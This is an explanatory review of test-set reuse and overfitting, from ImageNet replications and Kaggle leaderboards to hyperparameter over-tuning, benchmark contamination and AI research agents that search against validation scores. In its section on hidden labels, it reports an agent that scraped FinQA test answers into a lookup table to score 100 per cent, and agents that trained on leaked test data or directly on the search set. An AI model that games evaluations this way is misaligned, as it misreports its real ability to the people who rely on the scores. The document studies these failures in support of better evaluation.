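In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which had both been in intense use for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took unused images from the larger collection behind the original, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done before. For ImageNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period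 to the originals and paid crowd workers to pick out those that showed each class. The new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000 images and the new ImageNet set had 10,000. The researchers then used both sets to test existing models from a decade of research.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (Recht et al., 2019) evaluated existing models on new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, built by closely following the original dataset creation processes. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

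| Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 points |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

Three things may contribute to a drop of this kind. The old score may contain sampling overfit, the new images may be systematically harder, or the new sample may be harder by chance. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for at most about one point at 95 per cent confidence.

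The results of a single model cannot separate overfitting from harder images, but a series of models can. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the same images, so sampling overfit should have inflated their old scores the most. Suppose a later model leads an earlier one by five points on the old test set, and two of those points come from luck with the old images. On equally difficult new images its lead would shrink to three points. Recht and colleagues found that leads grew instead. The new accuracy closely followed a straight line in the old one:

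CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

A five-point lead on the old images became a lead of about 8.5 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 5.6 points on the new ImageNet images.

Slopes above 1 need an explanation too, and harder images can supply one. In a simple model that Recht and colleagues sketch, each classifier has a skill s, the difficulty of the images is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

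accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every classifier. For the two CIFAR-10 models in the table it falls by 0.45 and 0.44, so a single increase in difficulty accounts for both the 2.9-point drop and the 11-point drop. For the two ImageNet models it falls by 0.36 and 0.31. The extra loss for the newer model leaves room for a little sampling overfit, though a different spread of difficulty could also cause it. Recht and colleagues present the model as an illustration and not as the true explanation.

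They also tested how much the choice of images affects accuracy. For each candidate photograph, they recorded the fraction of crowd workers who had selected it as an example of its class. They then built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool, with average selection rates of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points respectively. Changing the sampling rule therefore moved accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks developed after AlexNet. The original images had an average selection rate of 0.71, slightly below the 0.73 of the new set on which accuracy fell by 11.8 points, so the selection rate does not capture everything that makes an image hard.

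Reuse could still have caused overfitting without changing the ranking or the slopes, if it inflated all the scores by the same amount. Recht and colleagues say that detecting this would probably take a second test set drawn at random from the same source as the first.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions divide the test data into a public and a private part, usually at random. Contestants submit predictions for all the test examples without knowing which part each is in. During the competition they see only their public score, but the private score decides the final ranking. Contestants can therefore use the public part as a search set, while the private part provides a nearly independent check.

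*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Of these, 34 used plain accuracy as the score. In most of the 34, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within two points of zero, and it was positive about as often as negative. In the four with the most submissions (5,859 to 35,247 each), gains in public accuracy came with matching gains in private accuracy.

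One of the four, on recognising spoken words, had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public examples. Someone trying to exploit that many scores could have greatly inflated their public score. Yet among the best tenth of submissions, private accuracy was on the whole slightly higher than public accuracy. In another, on predicting insurance purchases, the best tenth had public scores about one point higher than their private scores, which may be mild overfitting.

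Five accuracy competitions had large gaps, and all five had flawed or very small test sets. In one, the organisers confirmed that the public and private parts were not comparable random samples. Another had about 4,000 examples, but they came from the brain recordings of only seven people. The other three had a public set of 90 examples or private sets of 100 and 209. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting from reuse, but note that a reliable recommendation needs broader study.

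Their most sensitive test calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the observed one. Many gaps were larger than chance would explain, especially among the best submissions. This is probably partly because the test assumes that each submission has its own random split, when all submissions in a competition share one. If the public part happens to contain more hard examples, everyone's public score is lower. This happened in the photo-quality competition that Blum and Hardt used to test the Ladder, their protected leaderboard. The top 50 submissions generally did slightly worse on its 3,600 public examples than on its 8,400 private ones. Also, with very large test sets, even a trivial gap is statistically significant.

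Kaggle users often look at changes in rank, which can be large even without overfitting. If two hundred teams have nearly equal scores, a random change of a tenth of a point can move a team fifty places. Roelofs and colleagues therefore compared scores rather than ranks.

One well-documented fall in rank did come from overfitting. In a 2014 competition with nearly 2,000 participants to detect Higgs bosons in simulated collision data, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. A plot of its score against the adjusted parameter has a sharp peak on the public data and none on the private data. Of the Kaggle cases described here, this one most resembles an automated search.

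### Why reuse did so little harm

People who tune models rarely behave like the attackers in the theorems. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that researchers also submit very similar models, which further limits overfitting from test set reuse. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that, on average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85 per cent of images. The figure would have been 62 per cent if the models had made their mistakes independently.

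For models with an average accuracy of 75.6 per cent, agreement on 85 per cent of images corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.59. By the formula given earlier for correlated errors, the expected optimism in the best score is about 64 per cent of its value with independent errors. This reduction is useful, but similarity on this scale would not by itself eliminate a large overfitting problem.

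Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models, fixed in advance, a researcher could test on ImageNet's 50,000 test images and still have 95 per cent confidence that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. The ordinary union bound gives about 257,000 models, and accounting for the similarity between pairs of models gives about four times as many. If every model gets a shared group of easy images right and errs independently on the rest, the number rises to about 100 million. That assumption is not exactly true, but 60 of the 66 models correctly classified about 56 per cent of the images.

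These counts provide weaker guarantees when each model depends on earlier scores. A score on 50,000 images can take 50,001 values, so a worst-case guarantee for a third model must cover about 2.5 billion possible models, one for each pair of earlier scores. Similarity therefore helps explain why benchmarks lasted, but it does not guarantee that a long adaptive search is safe.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives an explanation based on the number of classes. Learning that a label is wrong reveals the right one if there are two classes, but rules out only one possibility if there are a thousand. If an attacker knows nothing about the labels and makes relatively few queries, the worst possible inflation is of order √(k/(nm)), ignoring logarithms, where k is the number of queries, n the number of examples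 and m the number of classes. The same inflation thus takes at least about m/2 times as many queries as with two classes.

Real attackers know more, since they can start from a good model. Feldman and colleagues built attacks on ImageNet that used a standard model's predictions. The most effective one considered only the few classes the model ranked most likely for each image, and it inflated accuracy by about three points with 5,000 queries. The majority-vote attack on two-class data with coin-flip labels would gain about ten points with the same numbers of queries and examples. Someone tuning a model in good faith would be unlikely to reproduce either attack.

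Class count can't be the whole explanation, because Roelofs and colleagues also found little overfitting in 40 competitions scored by AUC, a measure mostly used for two-class problems. Researchers may also unknowingly follow something like the Ladder by ignoring any model that does not clearly beat the previous best. Another possibility is that successful recipes have short descriptions, which leaves little room to encode accidents of the test set. The retrospective data do not show how much each factor contributed.

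### When tuning leads to a worse choice

The evidence from automated tuning is less reassuring. Hyperparameters are settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate or the depth of a decision tree. A tuning program tries many combinations and keeps the one with the best validation score. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed the records of seven large studies that had saved both validation and test results for every combination.

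Schneider and colleagues define over-tuning using the successive winners of a search. Each new winner has a better validation score than the last, but its test error may be worse. Over-tuning is the test error of the final winner minus the lowest test error of any winner so far. To compare tasks, they calculate relative over-tuning, which divides this difference by the largest improvement in test error that any winner achieved over the starting configuration. Suppose the starting configuration has a test error of 20 per cent, a later winner has 16 per cent and the final winner has 17 per cent. Over-tuning is one percentage point and relative over-tuning is 1/4, so the search lost a quarter of its largest improvement. If the final winner had a test error of 21 per cent, relative over-tuning would be 5/4. Any value above 1 means the search ended with a worse configuration than it started with,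 which they call severe.

They found no over-tuning in about 60 per cent of runs, and severe over-tuning in about 10 per cent. These percentages leave out the roughly 38.5 per cent of runs in which no winner improved on the default by more than 0.001, because dividing by a gain near zero gives meaningless ratios. Some of the excluded runs may also have ended worse than they began, so the share of severe cases among all runs could be higher or lower than 10 per cent. Measurement noise also makes over-tuning look somewhat more common than it is, because the lowest of several noisy test errors tends to be too low.

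Of the seven studies, one had almost no over-tuning, while two had it in more than half of their runs and severe cases in more than 15 per cent. One of those two allows a closer look at the causes because its designers systematically varied the amount of data, the learning algorithm and the validation method. Each of its 14,400 main runs tried 500 random configurations on a two-class problem.

In the smallest setting, each run had 500 labelled examples, and a single random fifth of them was used to validate every configuration. An accuracy near 80 per cent has a standard error of four points on 100 examples, and the program chose the best of 500 such scores. Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the runs. Having 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of over-tuning by nearly half. Repeated cross-validation, which uses each example for validation five times, reduced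 the odds by 38 per cent compared with a single split. The odds for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, were five times those for a simple linear method. Longer searches raised the odds at first, but the effect levelled off.

Reshuffling, which means drawing a new random split for each configuration instead of using the same one throughout, can bias the validation score and still lead to a better choice of configuration. In an experiment that tested several settings, reshuffling with a single validation split and AUC as the metric made the winning validation score more optimistic by about 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1. The chosen configurations still did better on test data, because the chance effects of one split no longer influenced the whole search. In other settings reshuffling did not help, and across all of them it slightly increased over-tuning.

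Setting aside a selection set also leaves less data for the search. Schneider and colleagues report that Lévesque, in an earlier study of 118 datasets, found that this loss of data made the final models worse. Repeated cross-validation is probably a better use of a few hundred examples.

Gains from automated search often carry over to test data. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (Witting, Yan and Viering, 2026), search programs chose from a fixed list of configurations using only validation results. The researchers measured the chosen configurations on separate test data by their regret, a rescaled measure of how far each fell short of the best configuration on the list. When the list covered many learning algorithms, average test regret over 200 trials was 12.2 for the best program and 19.5 for random search. If the best program had only been better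 at fitting the validation data, its advantage would have vanished on the test data. But an average over tasks can hide a minority of searches that ended badly, and Schneider and colleagues found such a minority.

The Kaggle results and the tuning results are compatible. Popular competitions often have tens of thousands of test examples and leave contestants plenty of room for real improvement. Over-tuning is worst when the validation set is small, the model is flexible and little real improvement is available, because a small error in the score can then decide which configuration wins.

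### How language-model benchmarks failed

Language-model benchmarks have a problem that a fresh sample of questions would often not reveal. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) describe developers using knowledge of a benchmark's task during training. For example, a developer might add many multiple-choice questions to the training data because popular benchmarks use that format. This is not leakage, since the model never sees the test questions, but it makes comparisons misleading because one model may have trained far more on the task than another.

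Researchers compared older and newer models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Newer models scored higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. The researchers then trained every model further on the same task-related data before testing it again. The newer models' advantage largely disappeared, which suggests that much of it had come from earlier training on similar data.

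This correction gives every model the same preparation before the test. It requires access to each model's weights and to suitable training data for each benchmark. The corrected score measures how well a model can do after preparation, so someone choosing a model to use as it is may care more about the uncorrected score.

Selective submission is a different problem, in which a company tests several private versions of a model and publishes only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could do this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes for the better of two anonymous answers. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4.

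If 27 versions were equally good and their ratings had independent errors, the highest rating would be about two standard errors too high on average. New votes on the winning version would remove that part of its lead, but not an advantage that came from finding a style voters like, such as longer or more flattering answers, because new voters would probably like it too. Private testing can therefore produce both sampling overfit and proxy failure, and the published ranking does not show how many versions a company tried.

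SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, failed because problems leaked into training data and some tests were faulty. A model writes a change to the code, and hidden tests check whether it solves the problem. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create this version, published an audit and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions.

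That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. The audit covered problems that models often failed, so the rate of faulty tests among the other 362 is probably lower. On a problem with a faulty test, a model that has memorised the original solution has an advantage over one that solves the problem correctly but differently. As scores approach the maximum, such problems account for more of the difference between the leading models.

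### Hidden, refreshed and retired test sets

Hiding the final test set is the most direct protection against sampling overfit, and Kaggle decides its winners this way. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions, compares them with the private leaderboards because some human submissions had overfitted the public ones. A hidden set must also be large enough to show clearly whether systems have overfitted. *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a search engine benchmark, compared a public leaderboard based on 5,793 queries with results on 45 private queries. The top public system had an expected rank of third or fourth on the private queries, depending on the measure. This fall of two or three places is weak evidence of overfitting, because the standard error is about eleven times as large with so few queries.

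Hiding a test set also becomes less effective as the set is reused. If a developer tests ten versions of a model on a hidden set and releases the best, the developer has used that set for model selection. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning each one into a validation set after a round of competition. This works best if the organisers collect all the data at once and divide it at random, because the sets then differ only by chance.

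If organisers instead write or collect new questions each year, they can keep answers out of older models' training data. But they also change the difficulty, and the 14-point spread among the three new ImageNet sets shows how much a small change in procedure can matter. They need to run old and new models on the same edition, as Recht and colleagues did, to tell whether models have improved. A new edition also doesn't stop developers from training on the test task, because practice with the format helps with new questions too.

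Retiring a benchmark prevents future misuse of its scores but does not correct the rankings already published. It also usually happens after the benchmark's problems are obvious. Regularly auditing the items that models fail could find faulty tests earlier, but it would miss those that models pass for the wrong reasons.

### What people's habits reveal about programs

The ImageNet and Kaggle results come from people who had reasons beyond the benchmark score to avoid overfitting. Researchers wanted methods that would work on other data, and Kaggle contestants knew that a private score would decide the prize. An automated optimiser given only a search-set score has neither incentive unless its designers add one. It may also combine candidates in ways that people would consider pointless.

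An automated search may produce candidates as similar to one another as human-designed models are, depending on what the program can change. In an automatic architecture search on CIFAR-10, Mania and colleagues found that pairs of candidates agreed on about 97.5 per cent of images, compared with about 94 per cent expected from their accuracy alone. That search could only rearrange a fixed set of building blocks. An agent that can rewrite any part of a program has far more freedom, and the older data don't show how similar its candidates would be.

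The tuning records come from programs, but most of those programs chose configurations at random or from a fixed grid. The records show what happens when a search picks the best of many noisy scores, but they are weaker evidence about adaptive reuse, because no configuration depended on an earlier score. Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two adaptive programs, over 250 trials each. Both adaptive programs over-tuned slightly more often but by smaller amounts, and one found clearly better configurations on average. This is encouraging for programs that adjust a few numerical settings.

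Historical records also omit much of what people tried. A researcher may train fifty models and publish one, or test several ways of filling in missing data without counting this as tuning. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, warn that such informal choices can exaggerate a model's reported performance. Nobody knows how many unpublished models influenced the published ImageNet models, so researchers cannot plot overfitting against the true number of trials. An automated search, by contrast, can log every candidate and score, and its designers can repeat it with a smaller search set or less detailed feedback.

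## Experiments with research agents that search against a validation set

Research agents based on language models do the same job as tuning programs, but they can rewrite any part of the training code. A typical agent starts with a task description and some labelled data. It writes a script that trains a model, runs the script, reads the validation score and any error messages, and edits the script to raise the score. It may repeat this hundreds of times. If the experimenters withhold a test set from the agent, they can later compare the validation and test scores of every version it wrote.

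### The gap on MLE-bench

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) studies such agents on 22 of the simpler past Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench. An agent had one graphics processor and 24 hours for each competition. It earned a medal if its final entry's score on the test data met the original contest's standard for one.

The agents build a tree of scripts. They can draft a new script, debug a broken one or improve a working one, and a search rule determines which script they work on next. The simplest rule, greedy search, always picks the script with the best score so far. Toledo and colleagues also tried an evolutionary rule and Monte Carlo tree search, which sometimes explores branches that look less promising.

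Each script computed its own score by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data, scoring on the remaining fifth, and averaging the scores after each fifth had been held out once. A separate language model then read the score from the script's printed output. Because each script did its own scoring, the scripts had no common search set. Two scripts could divide the data differently, and either could contain a mistake in its scoring code.

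At the end of its search, the agent submitted the script with the best validation score. Choosing the script with the best test score instead would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search rule. That gain is larger than the one from the paper's main improvement in agent design, which raised the medal rate from 39.6 to 47.7 per cent.

Toledo and colleagues call this systematic overfitting, but choosing by test score also benefits from luck in the test set. With 50 equally good scripts, an accuracy near 80 per cent, 2,500 test examples and independent errors, luck would raise the chosen script's test accuracy by about 1.8 points on average, which could be enough for a medal. No validation procedure could reproduce that gain. But the comparison includes only scripts that the agent wrote. If misleading validation scores led it to abandon a good idea early,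 choosing by test score at the end can't recover that idea. The 9 to 13 points could therefore overstate or understate the harm from unreliable validation scores.

Test scores can also influence a search through the people who design the agent. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) reports on a system tested on 22 MLE-bench competitions. Its developers could see test grades between versions, which influenced their later engineering. This made the test data a search set for the developers, so the paper presents its medal rate as a summary of the project, not as an estimate of how a finished agent would perform.

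### Hidden scoring in AIRA2

Many of the same researchers then built AIRA2, partly to find out what had caused the gap. Eight agents work in parallel, each with its own graphics processor. A central program picks an existing solution, favouring those with higher scores, and gives it to the next free agent to improve. Every candidate in every run uses the same 80/10/10 split into training, search and selection sets. When an agent submits a new solution, a separate container scores it on the search set and returns only the score. The solution with the best selection-set score becomes the final entry. Hambardzumyan and colleagues call this protocol Hidden Consistent Evaluation.

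To measure its effect, they also ran the system with the older procedure, in which agents choose their own splits and report their own scores. They used 30 MLE-bench competitions, most of medium difficulty, and planned three runs of each. They scored each run by the percentile rank its final entry would have had on the competition's leaderboard, where 100 is first place and 0 is last.

| Mean percentile rank | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
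|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Consistent Evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The differences in the last row come from subtracting the results in the paper's main table. The paper's text cites a plot and gives smaller gains, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours, without explaining the discrepancy. Each mean has a standard error of about 3.5 to 4.3 points, so the standard error of each difference is about 5.5 points if the errors are independent. The protocol clearly helped under either set of figures, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

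Under this protocol, the final model trains on only 80 per cent of the labelled data, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues did not retrain it on the rest before submission. The benefit of reliable scores outweighed the loss of training data.

### Whether the earlier overfitting was noise

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the overfitting reported in earlier work came from noise in the evaluation, not from agents memorising the data. If the search had been overfitting the search set, choosing the final entry by its search-set score should have given worse test results as the search went on. Under the new protocol, test results instead kept improving for the full 72 hours. Choosing by the selection set, which the search had never used, made only a marginal difference. The resulting entries ranked about 4 percentile points below the best possible choice at 24 hours and slightly closer to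 it at 72 hours.

This is good evidence that AIRA2 itself overfitted little, but weaker evidence about the older agents, because the protocol also hid the labels. Under the older procedure, an agent could see the labels of the data on which it scored itself, so it could tune its solution to them or even train on them. Hiding the labels would prevent this kind of overfitting, while fixing the split would stop an agent from benefiting from a lucky one. A run with a fixed split and outside scoring, but visible labels, would help to separate the two explanations.

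The older procedure was already 16.5 points behind after three hours, and the gap did not grow between 3 and 24 hours. This gives the noise explanation some support. If many of the scores were wrong, much of the gap should appear early, whereas overfitting through repeated use of a search set should start small and grow as the search continues.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe one such error in a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers a user preferred, or whether the user called it a tie. An agent's script stored the three outcomes as text but specified them as the numbers 0, 1 and 2 when it called the scoring function. The function then returned a loss of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted. Unlike more validation data, outside scoring helps here because the agent no longer writes the code that computes the score.

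The older procedure also did not clearly get worse over time, though it stopped improving. Hambardzumyan and colleagues write that its performance peaked early and then fell. But in their table, its mean rank fell by only half a point between 24 and 72 hours, far less than the standard error, and the share of runs that won a medal rose from 46.5 to 47.5 per cent.

Noise can also cause overfitting. A search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores keeps lucky candidates, which is sampling overfit even if no agent memorises anything. A fixed split can reduce this effect, because luck that all candidates share hardly changes their ranking. However, Schneider and colleagues found that in ordinary tuning, drawing a new split for each configuration sometimes led to better choices. The benefit in AIRA2 may therefore come more from the outside scoring than from the fixed split.

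Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more compute. They estimate that on tasks with heavy training, an agent that runs one experiment at a time can test roughly 1 to 20 candidates a day. At that rate, eight agents would test 24 to 480 in 72 hours. If candidates are equally good and have independent errors, the best score among 480 is on average about 3.0 standard errors too high, and the best among 48,000 about 4.2. Testing a hundred times as many candidates would increase this bias by only 40 per cent if they were all fixed in advance. But these searches use earlier scores to choose new candidates, and the majority-vote attack shows that the bias can then grow much faster. A 72-hour run cannot show how AIRA2 would behave after tens of thousands of scores.

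### Other agents with hidden test data

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between validation and test results for six research agents that all used the same language model, GPT-5.4. Each agent worked on 18 research tasks, such as making a classifier more robust, with three runs of 100 steps per task. Shared software ran the experiments and showed the agents only validation results. At the end, it ran a single test on the version with the best validation result.

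Zou and colleagues express improvement as a fraction of the distance between the worst and best possible values of each task's metric. The agents' average improvement on test data ranged from 0.132 to 0.193. The average difference between validation and test improvement ranged from 0.025 to 0.045, or 13 to 30 per cent of the same agent's test improvement. These differences are absolute values, so a run that did better on test than on validation data also increases the average, and even agents that didn't overfit would have a positive average. The difference did not correlate significantly with final performance across the 324 runs.

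Newer agents have more freedom. In *VibeTraining-Bench*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked six agents, including ones based on GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, to improve a nine-billion-parameter language model on five tasks. The agents could change the training data and the training method and, on two tasks, the harness. They received validation scores and records of what the model had done, while an isolated grader held the test data and used them once, on the final submission. The agents raised the model's average score across the five tests from 22.7 per cent to between 31.0 and 38.3 per cent. On programming problems from SWE-bench Verified, the agent based on GPT-6 Astra raised the score from 32.9 to 53.7 per cent, close to the 55.4 per cent scored by a version that human developers had trained further.

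These are real gains on hidden problems, but the best validation performance did not consistently carry over to the tests. For three of the five tasks, validation and test problems came from different benchmarks. In mathematics, for example, the agents received scores on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, and the test used the 2026 edition. An agent that leads on validation but falls behind on the test may therefore have overfitted, or the two sets of problems may require different abilities. Drawing both sets at random from one pool would remove the second explanation but make the test less demanding.

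### What hidden labels cannot prevent

Hiding the labels works only if the agent can't get them elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine-learning research. AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 of them, but when the researchers read the solutions' code, they found problems with five of the 11.

The clearest case of leakage was on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. The agent downloaded the original dataset from a public website, extracted the answers to the test questions and built a lookup table. It scored 100 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the best published system. On a task about what pronouns refer to, the agents trained on additional public data that turned out to contain the test examples. On a programming task, they used a model that had probably been trained on the benchmark's problems.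 For two tasks on comparing sentences, they chose models already trained on nearly the same task, which is closer to an unfair advantage than to leakage.

The six results without such problems came mostly from tasks where the agents trained a model from scratch, such as predicting the properties of molecules. Agents can also get high scores by using pretrained models or public copies of a benchmark, and a protocol that only hides the labels in its own files doesn't prevent this. MLE-bench may have a similar problem. Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out that many winning Kaggle solutions are public, so a longer search may work partly by giving the language model more chances to recall one.

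### Searching with one bit of feedback

AIRA2 limits who computes the score, but the agents still receive an exact number. Bertran and colleagues tested how much of that information an agent needs, using agents based on Claude Opus on eight datasets. The search agent, called the explorer, trained each model for a few minutes. In the ordinary runs it received exact scores, and the search-set and final-test scores stayed close on all eight datasets.

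In a second set of runs, the explorer received only one bit for each new model, indicating whether that model had beaten the best one so far. This is a variant of Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which additionally reveals a rounded score after each improvement. For both methods, counting the possible sequences of answers gives an error bound.

Suppose improvements occur at queries 1, 4 and 19. For a given program and random choices, these positions determine which model is the third best-so-far. The first query always counts as an improvement, because there is no earlier model to beat. With 50 queries, the other two improvements can fall in 49 × 48 / 2 = 1,176 ways, so there are at most 1,176 possible models at this point. In general, with T queries, the number of possible models at the j-th improvement is at most

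Nⱼ = (T − 1 choose j − 1).

The union bound then applies to this list. With probability at least 1 − δ, the score at every improvement is within

εⱼ = √( ln(2Nⱼ/δⱼ) / (2n) )

of the true value, where the δⱼ are shares of the permitted failure probability δ. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 queries and at most seven improvements, and divided a failure probability of 5 per cent equally among the seven. With n = 5,000 examples, the error bound is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh, where there are about 14 million possible models. Treating all fifty bits as free to vary would give 6.2 points for the final model.

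The experimenters must fix both limits before the search and stop it when it reaches either one. Longer searches have weaker guarantees. With 300 queries and 20 improvements, the same formula gives 8.7 points at the last improvement.

A sharper inequality narrows the intervals when accuracy is far from 50 per cent, because right-or-wrong outcomes then vary less. For the final CIFAR-10 model, with 94 per cent accuracy on the search set, the interval shrinks from 4.7 points on either side to 2.5 points below and 2.0 above. Across the five classification datasets, the widths ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points, and search-set accuracy differed from final-test accuracy by 0.0 to 1.9 points. If the intervals for two models do not overlap, the later model is better, with the stated confidence. The guarantee does not cover the other three datasets, because their losses have no fixed upper limit.

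On all eight datasets, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well as or slightly better than explorers with exact scores on the final test set. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly choose between approaches whose effects are large enough to register as a clear improvement. If so, an experimenter could withhold the exact scores with little loss in performance. This may not hold for searches that depend on many tiny gains, because they would soon use up the permitted number of improvements.

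### Reproducing a result from a short prompt

Bertran and colleagues also tested how much information the explorer's result contains. Each time the explorer found a new best model, a second agent read the record of the search and summarised the winning method in at most 32 or 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A third agent, the reproducer, then had to train a model using only this summary and the training set, without access to the search set or the explorer's code or notes.

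The summaries are terse. One for a sentiment classifier lists little more than a pretrained model, the optimiser, the learning rate and the batch size. Another, for a small language model, lists many choices using abbreviations such as "12L" for twelve layers.

If a summary has at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V, there are at most V^(B+1) possible summaries, and the union bound gives

ε = √( ((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

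With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 20 percentage points for 5,000 examples and 6 points for 50,000. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose. It treats random strings of tokens as being as likely as sensible instructions, although the summaries come from a much smaller set of familiar choices. Weighting summaries by their probability under a language model could tighten the bound, but how to construct suitable probabilities is still an open question.

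The main evidence is experimental. The reproducer succeeded if its search-set result was at most 5 per cent worse, in relative terms, than the explorer's. It succeeded for 38 of the 41 best-so-far models with either 32 or 64 tokens.

| Dataset | Task | Search set | Reproduced with 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | predict income from census data | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Gene expression (synthetic) | classify from 20,000 features | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
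| SST-2 | classify sentiment of film reviews | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | classify small photographs | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
| ImageNet | classify photographs into 1,000 classes | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | train an image generator | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| HH-RLHF | predict which answer people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| WikiText-103 | predict text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

The 5 per cent criterion is lenient on some of these tasks. As a control, Bertran and colleagues ran reproducers with an empty summary, and these did about as well as the explorer's first model. On SST-2 the controls averaged 91.1 per cent accuracy on the final test set, while the one-bit search ended with 94.3 per cent on the search set. On Folktables the figures were 79.2 and 81.9 per cent. Both controls are within 5 per cent of the searched model, so an agent with no information about the search would probably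 pass, and success on these two datasets is weak evidence that the summaries carried the explorer's discoveries.

The synthetic gene data provide a better test. On these data, the empty summary gave 61.8 per cent and the one-bit search ended at 74.9 per cent, so reproducing the later models required real information. In a separate experiment on text prediction, the explorer's final method had about 30 non-standard choices. Performance held up with summaries as short as 16 tokens but fell sharply at 8 tokens, which were too few to include details such as the batch size.

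### A stress test with direct access

If an explorer has overfitted its search set, a reproducer without that set should not be able to match its score. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the search-set examples and labels and told them their only goal was to maximise accuracy on that set. For several tasks they also made the search set much smaller, down to 200 images for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels. The explorers soon began to train on the search set.

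The explorers produced 102 best-so-far models. The researchers counted a model as overfitted if its search-set result was more than 10 per cent better than its final-test result, again in relative terms. Thirty-eight models met this criterion. Reproducers then worked from summaries of up to 128 tokens. The researchers flagged a model if its search-set result was more than 5 per cent better than the reproducer's. They flagged all 38 overfitted models and 6 of the other 64.

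Perfect detection is less surprising than it looks, because the reproducer trains only on the training set and its search-set result should therefore be close to the explorer's final-test result. If the explorer's search-set result is inflated by more than 10 per cent, it will almost always exceed the reproducer's by more than 5 per cent. The experiment does not show whether the method could detect an inflation of 2 or 3 per cent, which is more likely in an ordinary search.

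The agents in the stress test also overfitted by training directly on the search set, which amounts to leakage. The reproducers were instructed to ignore any part of a summary that mentioned validation data, and they had no such data to use anyway. A search that overfits through scores alone might instead produce, for example, an unusual combination of settings that happens to suit the search set. A summary could pass on those settings, and the reproducer might then inherit part of the false gain.

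False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use, where overfitting is rarer. If 20 models in 1,000 were badly overfitted, then at the rates in the experiment the test would flag all 20 and about 92 of the other 980, so fewer than one alarm in five would be correct. A failed reproduction can also mean that a sound method needs a longer description. Bertran and colleagues attribute the three failures in the ordinary runs to missing detail. The test is therefore best for deciding which results to examine more closely.

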